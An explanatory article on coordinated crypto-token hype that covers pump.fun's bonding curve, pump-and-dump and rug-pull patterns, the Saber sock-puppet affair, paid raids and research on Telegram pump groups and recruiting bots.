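# Coordinated crypto hype: sock puppets, paid influencers and AI-generated community posts

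## How a token gains value from attention

Coordinated crypto hype is the organised promotion of a cryptocurrency token through posts, replies and chat messages that seem to come from many independent supporters. Its organisers usually own the token or take money from someone who does. Some run several accounts, while others pay influencers, reward ordinary users for posting, or have software write the comments. Stock promoters used similar methods long before blockchains, but the methods work unusually well for some crypto tokens because almost nothing but new buyers holds up the price.

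### Tokens, memecoins and launchpads

A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. The relevant tokens are those people buy mainly in the hope that the price will rise. Owners keep them in wallets, which are accounts on the ledger. Anyone can open as many wallets as they like without giving a name.

A memecoin is a token built on a joke, an image or a personality, with no cash flow or product behind its price. Dogecoin, the best-known example, began in December 2013 as a joke by two software engineers about a picture of a Shiba Inu dog. It gained a devoted following, and some companies now accept it as payment (Mancino, 2025, *The Memecoin Phenomenon*).

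Anyone can now make a memecoin in a few minutes at most by using a launchpad, a site where people create tokens and sell them at once. The dominant launchpad, pump.fun, opened in January 2024 on the Solana blockchain. The creator fills in a form with a name, a ticker symbol, a picture and an optional description, then approves it from a wallet. According to Solana Compass' *On-chain activity*, this costs nothing beyond the network's small fee, and the token can be traded as soon as it exists. Nobody checks who the creator is. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, counted 200,443 launches in 88.3 hours at the end of September 2026, or about 38 a minute. Among launches with a complete record, 53% never had more than 1 SOL (Solana's currency) invested in them at any one time.

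A share in a company gives its owner a claim on profits, so an investor who never sells can still earn something. A memecoin carries no such claim, so its owner gains by selling to someone who will pay more. One type of pump.fun token, introduced in September 2026, does pay trading fees to its holders, but those payments also come out of other people's trades. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to the economist John Maynard Keynes's "beauty contest", a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Memecoin traders likewise try to guess what other traders will want, and those traders are guessing too.

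Buyers have little to go on besides signs of other people's interest. *Manufactured Authenticity* (Long and Huang, 2026) lists the signs pump.fun users rely on: early purchases, price movement, the pace of trading, the number of comments, and the number of different wallets holding the token. Some automated trading programs also use reply and holder counts as buying signals. The card advertising each token shows its name, logo, age and market value, but not whether its creator has launched hundreds of others or whether the first few buyers are one person with several wallets.

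### The bonding curve

Someone who buys a new token on pump.fun trades with a contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the token's supply and sets its price by a formula called a bonding curve. Every token has a supply of one billion, of which the contract sells 793.1 million for SOL and holds back 206.9 million for later. The contract also buys tokens back at the current price, so an owner can always sell, though perhaps for very little.

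Ding, Luo and Xu, in *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, set out the formula. The contract starts with two notional balances, 30 SOL and 1,073,000,191 tokens. Nobody deposits those 30 SOL. They exist only on paper, so that the formula gives a price before anyone has bought. Every trade must then leave the product of the two balances unchanged, at

k = 30 × 1,073,000,191, or about 32.19 billion.

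Once buyers have deposited x SOL, the SOL balance is x + 30, so the token balance has to be k/(x + 30). The buyers between them hold the difference:

y = 1,073,000,191 − k/(x + 30).

The price is the amount of SOL that one further token costs, which is the slope dx/dy:

price = (x + 30)²/k.

At the opening, x is 0 and the price is 900/k, or about 28 SOL for a billion tokens. When x reaches 85 SOL, the price is 13,225/k, about 14.7 times the opening price. The table tracks one SOL spent at different moments, ignoring fees.

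| SOL already in the curve | Price, as a multiple of the opening price | Tokens the next 1 SOL buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 34.6 million |
| 20 | 2.8 | 12.6 million |
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.0 million |
| 84 | 14.4 | 2.5 million |

The first buyer thus gets about seven times as many tokens for the same money as someone who arrives after 50 SOL, but can profit from this only after others buy. If the first buyer spends 1 SOL and sells straight away, the contract pays back the same 1 SOL. If other people put in another 49 SOL first, the first buyer's 34.6 million tokens sell for about 6.3 SOL, a gain of 5.3. The contract then holds about 43.7 SOL, while the remaining owners paid in 49, so their shortfall of 5.3 SOL equals the first buyer's gain.

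Gafarov explains that a sale on the curve needs no counterparty, but its proceeds cannot exceed the real SOL that buyers have put in. Early profit is a transfer from later buyers. To profit, an early holder needs those buyers to arrive and needs to sell before too many other early holders do.

The market value on a token's page can be much higher than the amount of SOL available to pay sellers. When the curve sells out, the contract holds about 85 SOL, but the last price values the full billion tokens at roughly 410 SOL and the 793 million in buyers' hands at about 326 SOL. A few owners can sell near the displayed price, but they cannot all do so.

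Fees make the sum slightly worse for everyone who trades. Marino and colleagues give a charge of 1.25% on each purchase or sale, of which 0.30% goes to the creator and 0.95% to pump.fun. Buying and immediately selling therefore loses about 2.5%, and a creator earns something from a busy market even without selling a single token. (These settings are not permanent. Pump.fun has an administrative key that can change both the fees and the curve's starting values.)

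A token that sells out its curve "graduates". The 85 SOL and the reserved tokens move into a pool on PumpSwap, pump.fun's own exchange, where trading continues under the same constant-product rule but without the notional balances. Later buyers are still needed, since the SOL in the new pool is money that earlier buyers paid in. Few tokens graduate. Marino and colleagues found that 4,338 of the 655,770 tokens created in September 2025 did, about one in 150. Mancino put the daily rate for late 2024 at under 2%. Kamat has withdrawn a much lower figure that spread widely in the summer of 2026. *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* (Kamat, 2026) explains that the data collector monitored most tokens closely only for their first few minutes, so "not graduated" meant only that no graduation had been recorded.

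The direction of gains and losses in trading records fits the formula. Ding and colleagues took 6,000 pump.fun tokens, half from before the launch of President Trump's memecoin in January 2025 and half from after, and weighted them to represent the whole platform. When creators had not used hidden wallets to buy at launch, they made an average of $104 per token, while other traders lost an average of about $5 each. Most of these markets are tiny, and the median token drew nine traders. Gafarov likewise found that late buyers as a group lost money. A simulated trader who copied the early groups, buying at the first visible sign of one, also lost money in all 32 versions of the test. That study covers less than four days, so its numbers may not hold in a calmer or wilder market.

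### Who takes part, and where they talk

The creator launches the token and may buy it before anyone else, at the lowest price on the curve. Pump.fun's *Launch and trade memecoins on Solana* advertises "no presales, no team allocations". This is accurate in that nobody receives tokens for free, but a creator who buys first can still get a large share of the supply for very little money.

Other early buyers include the creator's associates and strangers who use software to spot new launches, whom traders call snipers. Snipers buy within about two seconds, and Ding and colleagues found purchases that fast in 84% of tokens. So when an ordinary person thinks they have found a token early, someone else has usually already bought it.

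Influencers, whom the crypto trade calls KOLs ("key opinion leaders"), bring an audience, sometimes in return for cheap tokens or a fee. Their trades, like their posts, can attract buyers. Tracking sites rank the wallets of well-known traders and let users copy every purchase automatically, but the copier always buys further along the curve. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes late entry as "mechanically penalized". Marketing agencies sell promotion and often act as intermediaries between a project and its influencers. Community managers answer questions, moderate, post announcements and organise supporters on the project's public channels. Much of this is ordinary customer service, and the person doing it may not know what the creator plans to do with their own tokens.

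Retail buyers are private individuals spending their own money. They tend to arrive last and to know the least about who already holds the token and how much they hold. The roles can overlap. For example, a creator can also be the first buyer, manage the community and pose as several fans.

Most of the talk happens on Telegram, Discord and X. Telegram is a messaging app with private groups, where members chat, and public channels, where an administrator broadcasts to an unlimited number of followers. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (Moura, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisers of price schemes plan in closed groups, then post a burst of messages in open channels to attract buyers. The study covered only public channels, so the planning in closed groups is a hypothesis. Discord hosts chat servers divided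 into topic rooms, with moderators and ranks for members. Projects use it mainly to keep people who have already joined informed and involved. Strangers first come across a token on X, formerly Twitter, because posts are public and anyone can see the replies, likes and reposts under them. Moura and colleagues review earlier research that described X as a gateway into pump groups.

People also discuss tokens on Pump.fun itself, where anyone with a Solana wallet can comment on any token. Each trade briefly moves the token to the site's front page. Attention brings purchases, which bring more attention, so a promoter benefits from being able to supply the first round of either. Later sections examine how much fake comments add.

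### Pump-and-dump, rug pull and wash trading

In a pump-and-dump, the organisers choose a token with a market small enough for a modest sum to move its price. They raise the price through hype and coordinated buying, then sell once outsiders have bought in, and the price collapses for those still holding the token. DePaul University's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Rug Pulls* describes the typical memecoin version, in which a token is created, influencers and Telegram groups hype it while insiders build up a large part of the supply, and the insiders then sell to retail traders.

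A rug pull is a sudden exit in which the creator and other insiders cash out and abandon the project. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) summarises research on Solana that distinguishes three kinds: abusing special powers over a token, withdrawing the money that backs its market, and plain pump-and-dump selling. Mancino writes that pump.fun's launch process prevents rug pulls, while Ding and colleagues treat them as a constant danger there. Both are partly right, depending on the kind of rug pull. A token's supply is fixed, and when it graduates, the protocol destroys the claims to the new pool's starting money, so the creator cannot simply withdraw it. But the creator can still sell a large holding into the curve. In Ding and colleagues' sample, the creator made the largest of the first ten sales after the price peak in about half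 of all cases.

In wash trading, one person repeatedly buys and sells the same amount of a token between wallets they control. This raises the trade count and makes the market look busy, while their holding barely changes. Ding and colleagues detected it in only 4% of tokens, perhaps because the fees on so many trades would be high. They looked for repeated trades of identical size, so they would miss someone who varied the amounts.

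A price chart alone isn't enough to apply any of these labels. Most memecoins collapse, and the price can fall in much the same way whether the crowd lost interest or someone planned the crash. *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (2026) therefore classifies a crash with concentrated selling as a pattern of behaviour but doesn't call it manipulation, which would require evidence of what the sellers intended.

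A token's lively community can be real. Dogecoin, for example, attracted real supporters, and people do gather around a joke, make pictures for it and urge their friends to buy, knowing they may lose the money. Their enthusiasm moves the price in the same way as a fake crowd's would, and late buyers can lose just as much. But a fake crowd also misleads buyers about how many people have independently decided that the token is worth having, and a buyer with little else to go on may stake money on that false belief.

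## Sock puppets and the pretence of independent people

A sock puppet is an account that passes for a separate person, although whoever controls it also speaks through at least one other account. When ten accounts praise a token, their posts are much weaker evidence for a buyer if one person wrote them all than if ten people looked at the token and liked it.

### What counts as a sock puppet

Whether an account passes for a separate person depends on its audience. Many people have one account under their own name for friends and work, and another under an invented name for crypto. As long as the two have different audiences, nobody counts them as two opinions on the same question. That changes when one account recommends the other, or when both post in the same discussion and agree.

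A pseudonym alone doesn't make an account a sock puppet. The name "Satoshi Nakamoto" conceals the identity of Bitcoin's creator, but as far as anyone knows, the creator didn't also join any argument under another name. A declared second account isn't a sock puppet, because readers can see from the profile whose it is. A labelled bot that posts price alerts isn't one either, because readers can see that it's automated.

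Sock puppets deceive readers about how many people are speaking, while impersonators use a particular real person's name and picture to deceive them about who is speaking. One account can do both, for example if a token's creator sets up a fake celebrity profile and thanks the "celebrity" for buying.

Sock puppetry is an example of what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one party gains undue influence over a network by creating many false identities. A token's creator can also do this with purchases, by buying the token from five wallets so that it seems to have five early buyers.

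### Why pseudonyms make policing hard

Crypto projects often have partners with no surname, no employment history and a computer-generated face, which would worry people in most other businesses. Many of these partners are honest. CoinDesk (2022), in an opinion piece on the Saber affair described below, acknowledged that blockchain developers have many good reasons to protect their real names, but warned that the custom adds risk. Someone known to control large sums can attract thieves, and in some countries a developer can get into legal trouble for writing financial software. An invented name also lets people judge the code without first asking where the developer went to university.

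Some of the people who expose deception also use pseudonyms. One is ZachXBT, the investigator whose findings on a network of X accounts appear later in this section. Another is 0xngmi, the developer of the data site DeFiLlama, which corrected the figures that Saber had inflated. Each has a long public record under one name, which anyone can check.

Demanding passports would drive out people like these, but without any identity check a moderator cannot easily tell eleven developers from one developer with eleven accounts. The usual substitutes for a name are weaker than they look, since followers and old accounts are for sale. Working software is harder to fake, but one able programmer can write a lot of it, as one did at Saber.

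### Saber's eleven developers

Saber was an exchange on Solana for stablecoins, tokens meant to stay at a fixed price, usually one dollar. It was a decentralised finance (DeFi) protocol, a service such as trading or lending that programs on a blockchain provide. Two brothers, Ian and Dylan Macalinao, ran Saber, which was the biggest DeFi protocol on Solana for a time in 2021. They used their reputation to start a $100 million venture capital fund, according to Nelson (2022), in *Crypto Developers Reveal the Perils of Anonymity*.

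In August 2022 CoinDesk revealed that Ian Macalinao had posed as eleven of the outside developers who built protocols on top of Saber. This made it look as though Saber's success had drawn in a crowd of independent developers. CoinDesk's *The "multiple personality" that once "falsified" 70% of Solana's TVL is now looking towards Aptos* (2022), a translated edition of the exposé, drew on an unpublished blog post that Macalinao had written in March 2022.

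The "TVL" in that title is total value locked, the measure he set out to raise. It is the market value of all the tokens that people have deposited in a protocol, and investors use it much as they might use deposits to judge a bank. *Towards Verifiability of Total Value Locked (TVL) in Decentralized Finance* (Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual calculation, in which a protocol's TVL is the sum of each token's amount times its price, and a blockchain's TVL is the sum across its protocols.

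Deposit receipts allow the same dollar to be counted more than once. Someone who deposits a dollar in Saber gets a receipt, a token that gives them a claim on that dollar. The receipt has a market price of about a dollar and can be deposited in a second protocol, which may issue its own receipt, and so on. If d dollars pass through n protocols in this way, the total comes to n × d, although depositors can only withdraw d.

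Cashio, one of the secret projects, shows the whole chain. It launched in November 2021, issued a stablecoin called CASH in exchange for Saber receipts, and then sent the receipts onward. The table follows one dollar, ignoring interest and price changes. The supposed developers' names match the full list in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Ian Macalinao revealed to have pumped the total value locked on the Solana ecosystem*.

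| Where the deposit goes | Supposed developer | Total counted so far |
|---|---|---|
| Saber | The Macalinao brothers, openly | $1 |
| Cashio, which takes the Saber receipt | 0xGhostchain | $2 |
| Crate, which bundles receipts into baskets | kiwipepper | $3 |
| Arrow, which redirects the interest | oliver_code | $4 |
| Sunny Aggregator or Quarry, which pays rewards | Surya Khosla or Larry Jarry | $5 |

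Macalinao said that one dollar became six. Owners of CASH could deposit it in a pool at Sunny, which may be how he counted the sixth dollar. Users had little reason to object to the detour. One trader told CoinDesk that CASH earned 10% to 30% at Sunny, compared with 5% to 10% for plain Saber receipts. CoinDesk also asked two well-known Cashio users how it worked, and neither could explain it.

### How much of Solana's total was Saber's?

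By Macalinao's count, Saber and Sunny at their height made up $7.5 billion of the $10.5 billion locked on Solana, or 71%. This is consistent with DeFiLlama's data, which show both protocols peaking on 11 September 2021, Saber at $4.15 billion and Sunny at $3.4 billion. But Sunny's deposits were largely receipts for deposits in Saber, so much of that money was counted twice. If all of Sunny's deposits were Saber receipts, removing them would leave about $7.1 billion on Solana, and Saber would still hold some 58% of it.

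When Solana's total reached its later, higher peak of about $15 billion around 9 November, Saber's own deposits had fallen by 64% to roughly $1.5 billion, a tenth of the total, so the 71% doesn't apply to that peak. Macalinao believed his scheme had helped raise the price of SOL, which traded at $188 during the period he was describing. But crypto prices in general were rising that year, and nobody has separated out Saber's effect.

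### His reasons, and what the false names added

Macalinao gave several reasons. He called total value locked a vanity metric, yet it bothered him that Ethereum, the largest blockchain for DeFi, had so much more of it than Solana. He thought Ethereum's protocols were already stacked in a way that counted deposits twice, and he wanted the same for Solana. He had also been ridiculed for an earlier attempt to build a family of protocols on another blockchain, and false names shielded him from criticism while he worked.

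He had a point about the metric. Depositing a receipt from one protocol into another is common in DeFi and can benefit the depositor. Saggese and colleagues note that estimates of Ethereum's total at the end of 2024 ranged from about $80 billion to $190 billion, depending on who counted and what they included. So an honest developer could have stacked several protocols under one name and produced an equally inflated total.

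But the stack would have impressed fewer people without the false names. "TVL can only count if protocols are built separately," Macalinao wrote in the post, which CoinDesk (2023) later quoted. If only a few people build an ecosystem, he added, "it does not look as authentic". Eleven developers who each choose to build on Saber look like eleven endorsements of it, so the false names made an accounting quirk look like evidence of demand.

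They also removed the safeguard of independent review. When Sunny appeared in August 2021, some users hesitated to deposit because its developer, Surya Khosla, was unknown and had an AI-generated face as his profile picture. "Surya" told them that he knew Dylan Macalinao well in real life, and Dylan announced on Twitter that he felt good about putting money into Sunny and that the Saber team had audited its code. Doubtful users saw an experienced developer vouching for a newcomer, but "Surya" was Dylan's brother Ian, who had audited his own code. Ian also assured Cashio's users that he had personally audited its code, which he had written himself.

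Cashio's code was unsafe, in part because Macalinao had rushed to finish it before a Solana conference. On 23 March 2022 an attacker exploited it with fake collateral and took $52 million, later returning about $14 million. Macalinao drafted his confession three days after the theft. In it he admitted pushing hard for people to put more money into Cashio, and promised to repay victims from his own tokens if the attacker did not. By August 2022 he had neither repaid them nor confessed.

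Macalinao kept up the pretence. In July, a user who had lost about $300,000 on Sunny and Saber asked him to "pretend to be Surya for a day" and help release locked tokens. Macalinao ignored the request. He told other users that Sunny's main developer had lost most of his savings in the Cashio theft and needed encouragement. A week later, he said the developer was feeling better.

Common control is usually the hardest part of a sock-puppet case to prove, but the evidence here is unusually good. People familiar with the matter confirmed that the written confession was genuine. CoinDesk also found that many of the projects contained a configuration file that Macalinao said only he used. Former colleagues remembered that one persona would come online on Telegram just after another had logged off. In December 2021, five of the personas replied to the same tweet by a real developer within four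 minutes, but this is weaker evidence because CoinDesk couldn't establish who had typed the replies.

### What followed

Within a day, DeFiLlama stopped including double-counted deposits in its default totals, which cut Solana's displayed peak from $15 billion to $12 billion, CoinDesk (2022) reported. Saggese and colleagues describe a more thorough remedy that other researchers have proposed, "total value redeemable", which leaves out every token whose value comes from another crypto token. With that measure, one dollar in the Cashio chain would count once, whoever had built the protocols.

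The brothers left their venture fund, and their plan to move Saber to a new blockchain, Aptos, fell through. They handed some of the pseudonymous projects to another Solana protocol. In January 2023 CoinDesk reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US Department of Justice was investigating the brothers. Neither they nor the department commented. Saber kept running, and according to Unchained it had about $21.6 million locked that month, roughly half a percent of its peak.

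It isn't clear that the Macalinaos meant to steal from anyone. CoinDesk's opinion piece attributed most of users' losses to the Cashio theft, which an outsider committed. Using false names was still blameworthy, because people decide how much to risk on untested software partly by asking who else has looked at it, and the names misled Cashio's users about that.

### The network ZachXBT reported

Unlike Macalinao's personas, the accounts that ZachXBT described on X on 23 March 2026 had no products to show, only an audience. He wrote that he had found a network of more than ten accounts "manufacturing viral panic about war and politics" to steer people towards crypto scams, while a war in the Middle East dominated social media. CryptoPotato's *ZachXBT Uncovers Coordinated Network Exploiting Political Fear to Fuel Cryptocurrency Scams* (2026) sets out the pattern he alleged. The operators buy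 accounts that already have followers, post alarming news several times a day and repost it from their other accounts. Once the audience is large enough, the accounts promote a fake giveaway or a token, then change their usernames.

Some of the accounts used AI-generated personas. ZachXBT described one as a fake Asian version of Mario Nawfal, a well-known X personality. It had its own name and face, so it was closer to an invented person than to an impersonation. Real users with large followings unknowingly helped spread the posts whenever they angrily replied to or quoted them.

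ZachXBT's main evidence of coordination concerns a token called ORAMAMA, which ten accounts promoted on 22 February 2026 and never mentioned again. He put the profit at six figures, presumably in dollars. Soon after he published, eleven accounts blocked him at the same time.

BeInCrypto's *If Meme Coin Scammers Can Do This, What Happens When a Nation State Tries?* (2026) says ZachXBT traced the promotion itself on-chain, meaning in the blockchain's records. That can't be right, because the posts were on X. A blockchain can show which wallets bought ORAMAMA, when they sold and how much they gained, but not who wrote a post. ZachXBT wrote more cautiously that on-chain evidence "suggests" a six-figure profit. Linking a profitable wallet to the people behind the accounts takes further evidence, such as a payment between them or a wallet that one of them had used publicly.

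Anyone on X could see that the accounts posted on the same day, reposted one another and then went silent, and ZachXBT could also see the blocking. Together, these make coordination very likely. They are weaker evidence of common control, which the definition of a sock puppet requires. If ORAMAMA's creator had paid ten separate account owners, they too would have posted on the same day and then lost interest, and owners who shared a group chat could have agreed to block an investigator. That would be shilling, promotion that hides a payment or a stake, by ten real people. BeInCrypto takes the simultaneous blocking as a sign of a single operator. That is the more natural reading, particularly given the AI personas, but login records held by X would be much better evidence.

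### Bigotry as bait

Subjects other than war also get strangers to react. In September 2026, late in the US midterm campaign, researchers at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, noticed a series of AI-generated images about Muslims on X. *Crypto scammers are capitalizing on anti-Muslim bigotry* (Kaur, 2026) describes several. One showed a Muslim family at an airport under a sign saying they were leaving America because it did not respect their culture. Another showed a woman in a niqab, in a crowd, holding a placard with a threat to leave unless people stopped saying "Merry Christmas".

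People who share the prejudice in pictures like these pass them on, and people who are disgusted reply. Both reactions spread the post, and the reason for the attention hardly matters to someone who wants to sell a token.

The images are fabricated and hateful whoever posts them, but whether the accounts are sock puppets depends on who runs them and whether several belong to the same people. *From Generative AI to Crypto Exchanges* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2026) describes GOYIM, a memecoin that appeared on Solana on 1 February 2026 and took its name from a word in far-right slogans about hidden Jewish control. Its website combined antisemitic imagery with an AI meme generator. If real supporters use a tool like that to make the propaganda themselves, a bigoted token has a real crowd and may not need sock puppets.

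### Hard cases

A founder who runs an undeclared fan account for their own token is using a sock puppet, even if every post is true and the founder sincerely loves the project. A fan is by definition someone other than the founder, so the account adds a supporter who doesn't exist. Naming the founder in the profile would fix this. If an employee runs the fan account on their own initiative, it belongs to a separate person and isn't a sock puppet, as long as the employee doesn't pose as someone else. The employee's hidden interest in the price is still a problem, but it counts as shilling.

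A shared team account is the reverse case, in which several people write under one name. If the account carries the project's name, nobody overcounts the supporters. The case is harder to judge when team members take turns writing as an invented character, such as "Anna from support". Customers may feel cheated if they learn that Anna never existed, and the project would do better to tell them. But as long as she only answers questions on the project's behalf, she is a pseudonym for the team, and readers know that she represents the project. She becomes a sock puppet when the team uses her to tell another group how pleased she is with the tokens she bought.

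Whether a moderator who plants questions is using a sock puppet depends on the method. A moderator explaining that a token's supply is fixed can harmlessly post "people often ask whether we can create more tokens" from their own account, provided people do ask. If the moderator logs in as a curious newcomer, asks the question and then answers it from the official account, the newcomer is a sock puppet. Even if the answer is accurate, onlookers are misled into thinking that an outsider raised a doubt and was satisfied by the reply.

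A moderator could also get a friend to ask. The friend is a separate person with one account, so no sock puppet is involved, but the audience gets the same false impression. Counting the people behind the accounts can't detect this, because the deception depends on whether the friend is speaking for themselves.

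## Shilling and raids on Telegram, Discord and X

Shilling is promotion that hides a stake or a payment. For example, a moderator's friend who secretly owns a token is shilling when they ask a planted question about it. A raid is an organised rush of likes, replies and reposts on a chosen post, usually called from a Telegram or Discord group. Raiders often shill, but a fan whose profile says they own the token can join a raid without shilling.

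### Coordination, automation and concealment

People often call all of this "botting", a term that covers three things that can occur separately. Coordination means accounts act on a shared plan. Automation means software does the posting. Concealment means the people behind the posts hide something readers would want to know, such as a payment, a holding, or who controls the account.

| Example | Coordinated | Automated | Concealed |
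|---|---|---|---|
| An owner praises the token and doesn't mention owning it | No | No | Yes |
| A labelled bot posts price alerts | No | Yes | No |
| Declared owners answer a public call to repost an announcement | Yes | No | No |
| Paid raiders pose as ordinary fans | Yes | No | Yes |
| One person's bots pose as fans and repost together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can often find signs of coordination and automation in public posts. Concealment is harder to establish because the posts leave out the relevant facts, such as who paid for them.

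Some sellers of promotion benefit from confusion between human and organic activity. One marketing firm's press release (2025) advertised raids and memecoin shilling as "fully organic, fully human", and contrasted them with paid influencers and bots. Using human raiders avoids automation, but a raid that a project has bought is still coordinated, and the coordination is concealed if the raiders pose as ordinary fans.

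### From a private call to the public chat

In a raid, an organiser shares a link to an X post in the group and asks members to respond to it. MEXC, a crypto exchange, lists likes, reposts, comments, quote posts, memes and hashtags among the usual contributions. Raiding the project's own announcement makes it look popular, while raiding a famous person's post puts the raiders' replies in front of that person's audience. The Myosin Weekly, a marketing newsletter, recommends raids as a cheap way to "land top replies". It also describes ranks and regular payouts that keep raiders working, so what looks like enthusiasm can be paid work.

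Organisers can also recruit ordinary users to promote a project. *Unveiling the Risks of NFT Promotion Scams* (2023) describes prize draws for NFTs, which are unique digital collectibles. To enter, Twitter users had to follow the project and repost the advertisement, usually within a few hours or days. One draw offered tokens worth $100. The entrants were real people and the rules were public, but the project's follower count would have included people who only wanted the prize.

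An outsider who sees a raided post and wants to know more will probably end up on Telegram. Of the roughly 35,000 memecoin projects in *MemeChain* (2026), 81% linked to a Telegram chat or channel, 69% to X and only 7% to Discord. Among Solana projects, 0.7% linked to Discord.

In *The Doge of Wall Street*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2021) watched members of pump-and-dump groups join a coin's own Telegram group and Reddit community within minutes of a pump starting and spread false news there. A newcomer who had seen excitement on Twitter and went to the coin's community for a second opinion could get that opinion from the same promoters.

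### How trending lists turn activity into reach

A group can call on only its own members, but ranking systems help it reach outsiders, who make up most of the buyers it hopes to attract. X's recommended feed favours posts that attract responses, so a post with many early replies tends to get a larger audience. Exchanges and price-tracking sites also publish lists of "trending" tokens and "top gainers", often based on recent trading.

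La Morgia and colleagues describe the result as a snowball effect. Coordinated buying raises a coin's price and trading volume, which puts it on "top gainer" lists. Social media bots with large followings then post about the rise, and Telegram channels that sell trading advice recommend the coin. The organisers need no arrangement with the people who run these lists, bots and channels, and only have to supply enough activity to start the process.

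A token can reach trending lists with little outside money. On 24 June 2026, a Solana token called America250 appeared on them with 6,018 buyers, $2 million of trading and a market value that had reached nearly $5.5 million in under five hours. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, found that nearly all the buyers' wallets had received their money from the same hubs. Only about $22,000 had stayed in the market. One wallet held 99.3% of the supply, so at the displayed price everyone else's tokens were worth about $38,500 in total.

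Bitquery concluded that one person had staged the whole thing. One wallet held 99.3% of the tokens, which left only 0.7% for everyone else. Shared funding on its own can be innocent when the source is an exchange, since thousands of strangers withdraw from the same exchange wallets.

Busy comment sections can also be misleading. Long and Huang studied nearly a million pump.fun tokens from wallets that had each launched at least 15. Tokens whose descriptions used stock promotional phrases drew more replies, but their ownership was no more widely spread. The study doesn't show who wrote the replies, and stock phrases don't prove that software wrote the descriptions.

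### A raid by owners and a raid by bots

Suppose a token's announcement gets 200 admiring replies. If 200 token owners each wrote one from their own account, a reader who concludes that 200 people like the token is right about the number. The reader may still be misled, because someone asked the owners to reply and they all gain if the price rises. If only 20 owners replied and bots posted the other 180 replies, the reader is also wrong about how many people like the token.

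The size of a raid by token owners is limited by how many take part, so it gives some indication of the token's support. When an organiser adds bots, the size depends mostly on how much they were willing to spend. The two raids can look identical to someone scrolling past and can have the same effect on a post's ranking.

### Inside the pump groups

The most detailed account of how groups ran such campaigns predates pump.fun. La Morgia and colleagues joined more than 100 pump groups on Telegram and Discord and followed them daily between July 2017 and January 2021. They found 902 operations on four exchanges in the message histories of 20 groups. The groups favoured little-traded coins. More than half of the 340 coins with available price histories had traded less than $10,000 in the previous day.

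Administrators announced the exchange and the time in advance but kept the coin secret. A few minutes before the start, they closed the discussion rooms, partly so that nobody could spread doubt. After they named the coin and members began to buy, they supplied a piece of news and asked everyone to spread the word that the price was rising.

Members then shilled the coin on Twitter. Some reposted an announcement from its official account, and others wrote about the rising price, but none mentioned the pump. Even reposting a true announcement misled people, because it suggested a reason for the price rise and hid the real one. Other posts were false, such as a report that Nvidia had invested $50 million in a small coin.

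Knowing about the scheme didn't protect ordinary members from losing money. The largest group, Big Pump Signal, had more than 200,000 members on Telegram and 250,000 on Discord at its peak in January 2018. A member who had recruited 250 others could learn the coin's name ten seconds early. When the group pumped a coin called OAX, purchases by high-ranking members peaked two seconds before everyone else's.

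During that first peak, one sale of more than 4 bitcoin went through at 41% above the starting price. La Morgia and colleagues think an administrator had probably placed the order in advance, though they acknowledge that an outsider could have done so.

In later schemes, the group's own members became the main target. Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, examined 3,677 operations that 83 Telegram channels announced between May 2021 and January 2025, nearly all on the BNB Smart Chain blockchain. They recreated the state of the blockchain at each announcement and tested whether an ordinary buyer could have bought and resold the token. In 71.5% of the operations, the token was a "honeypot", whose code either blocked the trade or took more than 90% of its value as a fee. The creators and their associates profited in 99.3% of the honeypot cases the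 researchers analysed, and made more than $7 million in total.

On 11 October 2022, one channel told its members to buy a token called VAULT. Thirty-three wallets spent about $1,589 on it and received nothing. Wallets the creator had funded beforehand then pushed up the price and sold, so the chart looked like an ordinary pump. The administrator posted the chart, boasted of a 2,000% rise and deleted the token's address from the announcement, supposedly to protect latecomers, which also made it harder for new members to check what had happened. The trick depends on custom code in the token, so it wouldn't work with a standard pump.fun token, which the bonding-curve contract buys back.

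Both studies began with channels that advertised pumps. They show how these groups work, but not what share of all crypto promotion is fraudulent.

### Bots as recruiters

In 2019, bots did much of the recruiting for pump groups. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation*, collected tweets about more than 3,000 cryptocurrencies from March to May 2019. They followed the invite links in those tweets to Telegram and Discord chats, then followed the links in those chats. This gave them nearly 51 million messages.

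Researchers found 7,441 Twitter accounts that had shared invite links and ran them through Botometer, a program that scores how closely an account resembles a bot. 36.4% scored above 0.5, the researchers' cut-off for bots, and Twitter had already suspended another 19.9%. Bots and suspended accounts together made up 56.3% of the accounts, and 92.9% of the invite links they shared led to pump-and-dump channels, all but one of which were on Telegram.

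The 56.3% covers only accounts that shared invite links, about one in 770 of the Twitter users in the sample, so it is not the share of bots on crypto Twitter. It also counts every suspended account as deceptive, although Twitter suspends people for other reasons. The evidence of organisation is stronger, since the researchers found 69 clusters of at least ten such accounts, 56 of which promoted a single Telegram channel.

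Nizzoli and colleagues found just one pump-and-dump server on Discord and no Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, and called the platform a "reasonably healthy" environment. But their software classed only 59 of the 1,755 Discord servers they reached as mainly about cryptocurrency. Most of the 1,755 were about games and entertainment. Big Pump Signal had 250,000 Discord members little more than a year earlier, so the low count may partly reflect which servers the links happened to reach.

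### From message bursts to price jumps

Moura and colleagues searched for pumps without first choosing suspicious channels or coins. Their sample covers more than 20 million messages from 14,499 public Telegram channels on all sorts of subjects. The study appeared in September 2026, but the messages date from July 2021 to July 2022, before pump.fun existed. The researchers trained a language model to recognise messages about crypto, because coin names like "Jesus" and "Skate" would otherwise have produced many false matches.

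They then counted each coin's daily mentions. A day qualified as a burst if the count was more than about 3.5 times the average for ten nearby days, five before and five after, leaving out the days immediately on either side. They found 9,799 bursts.

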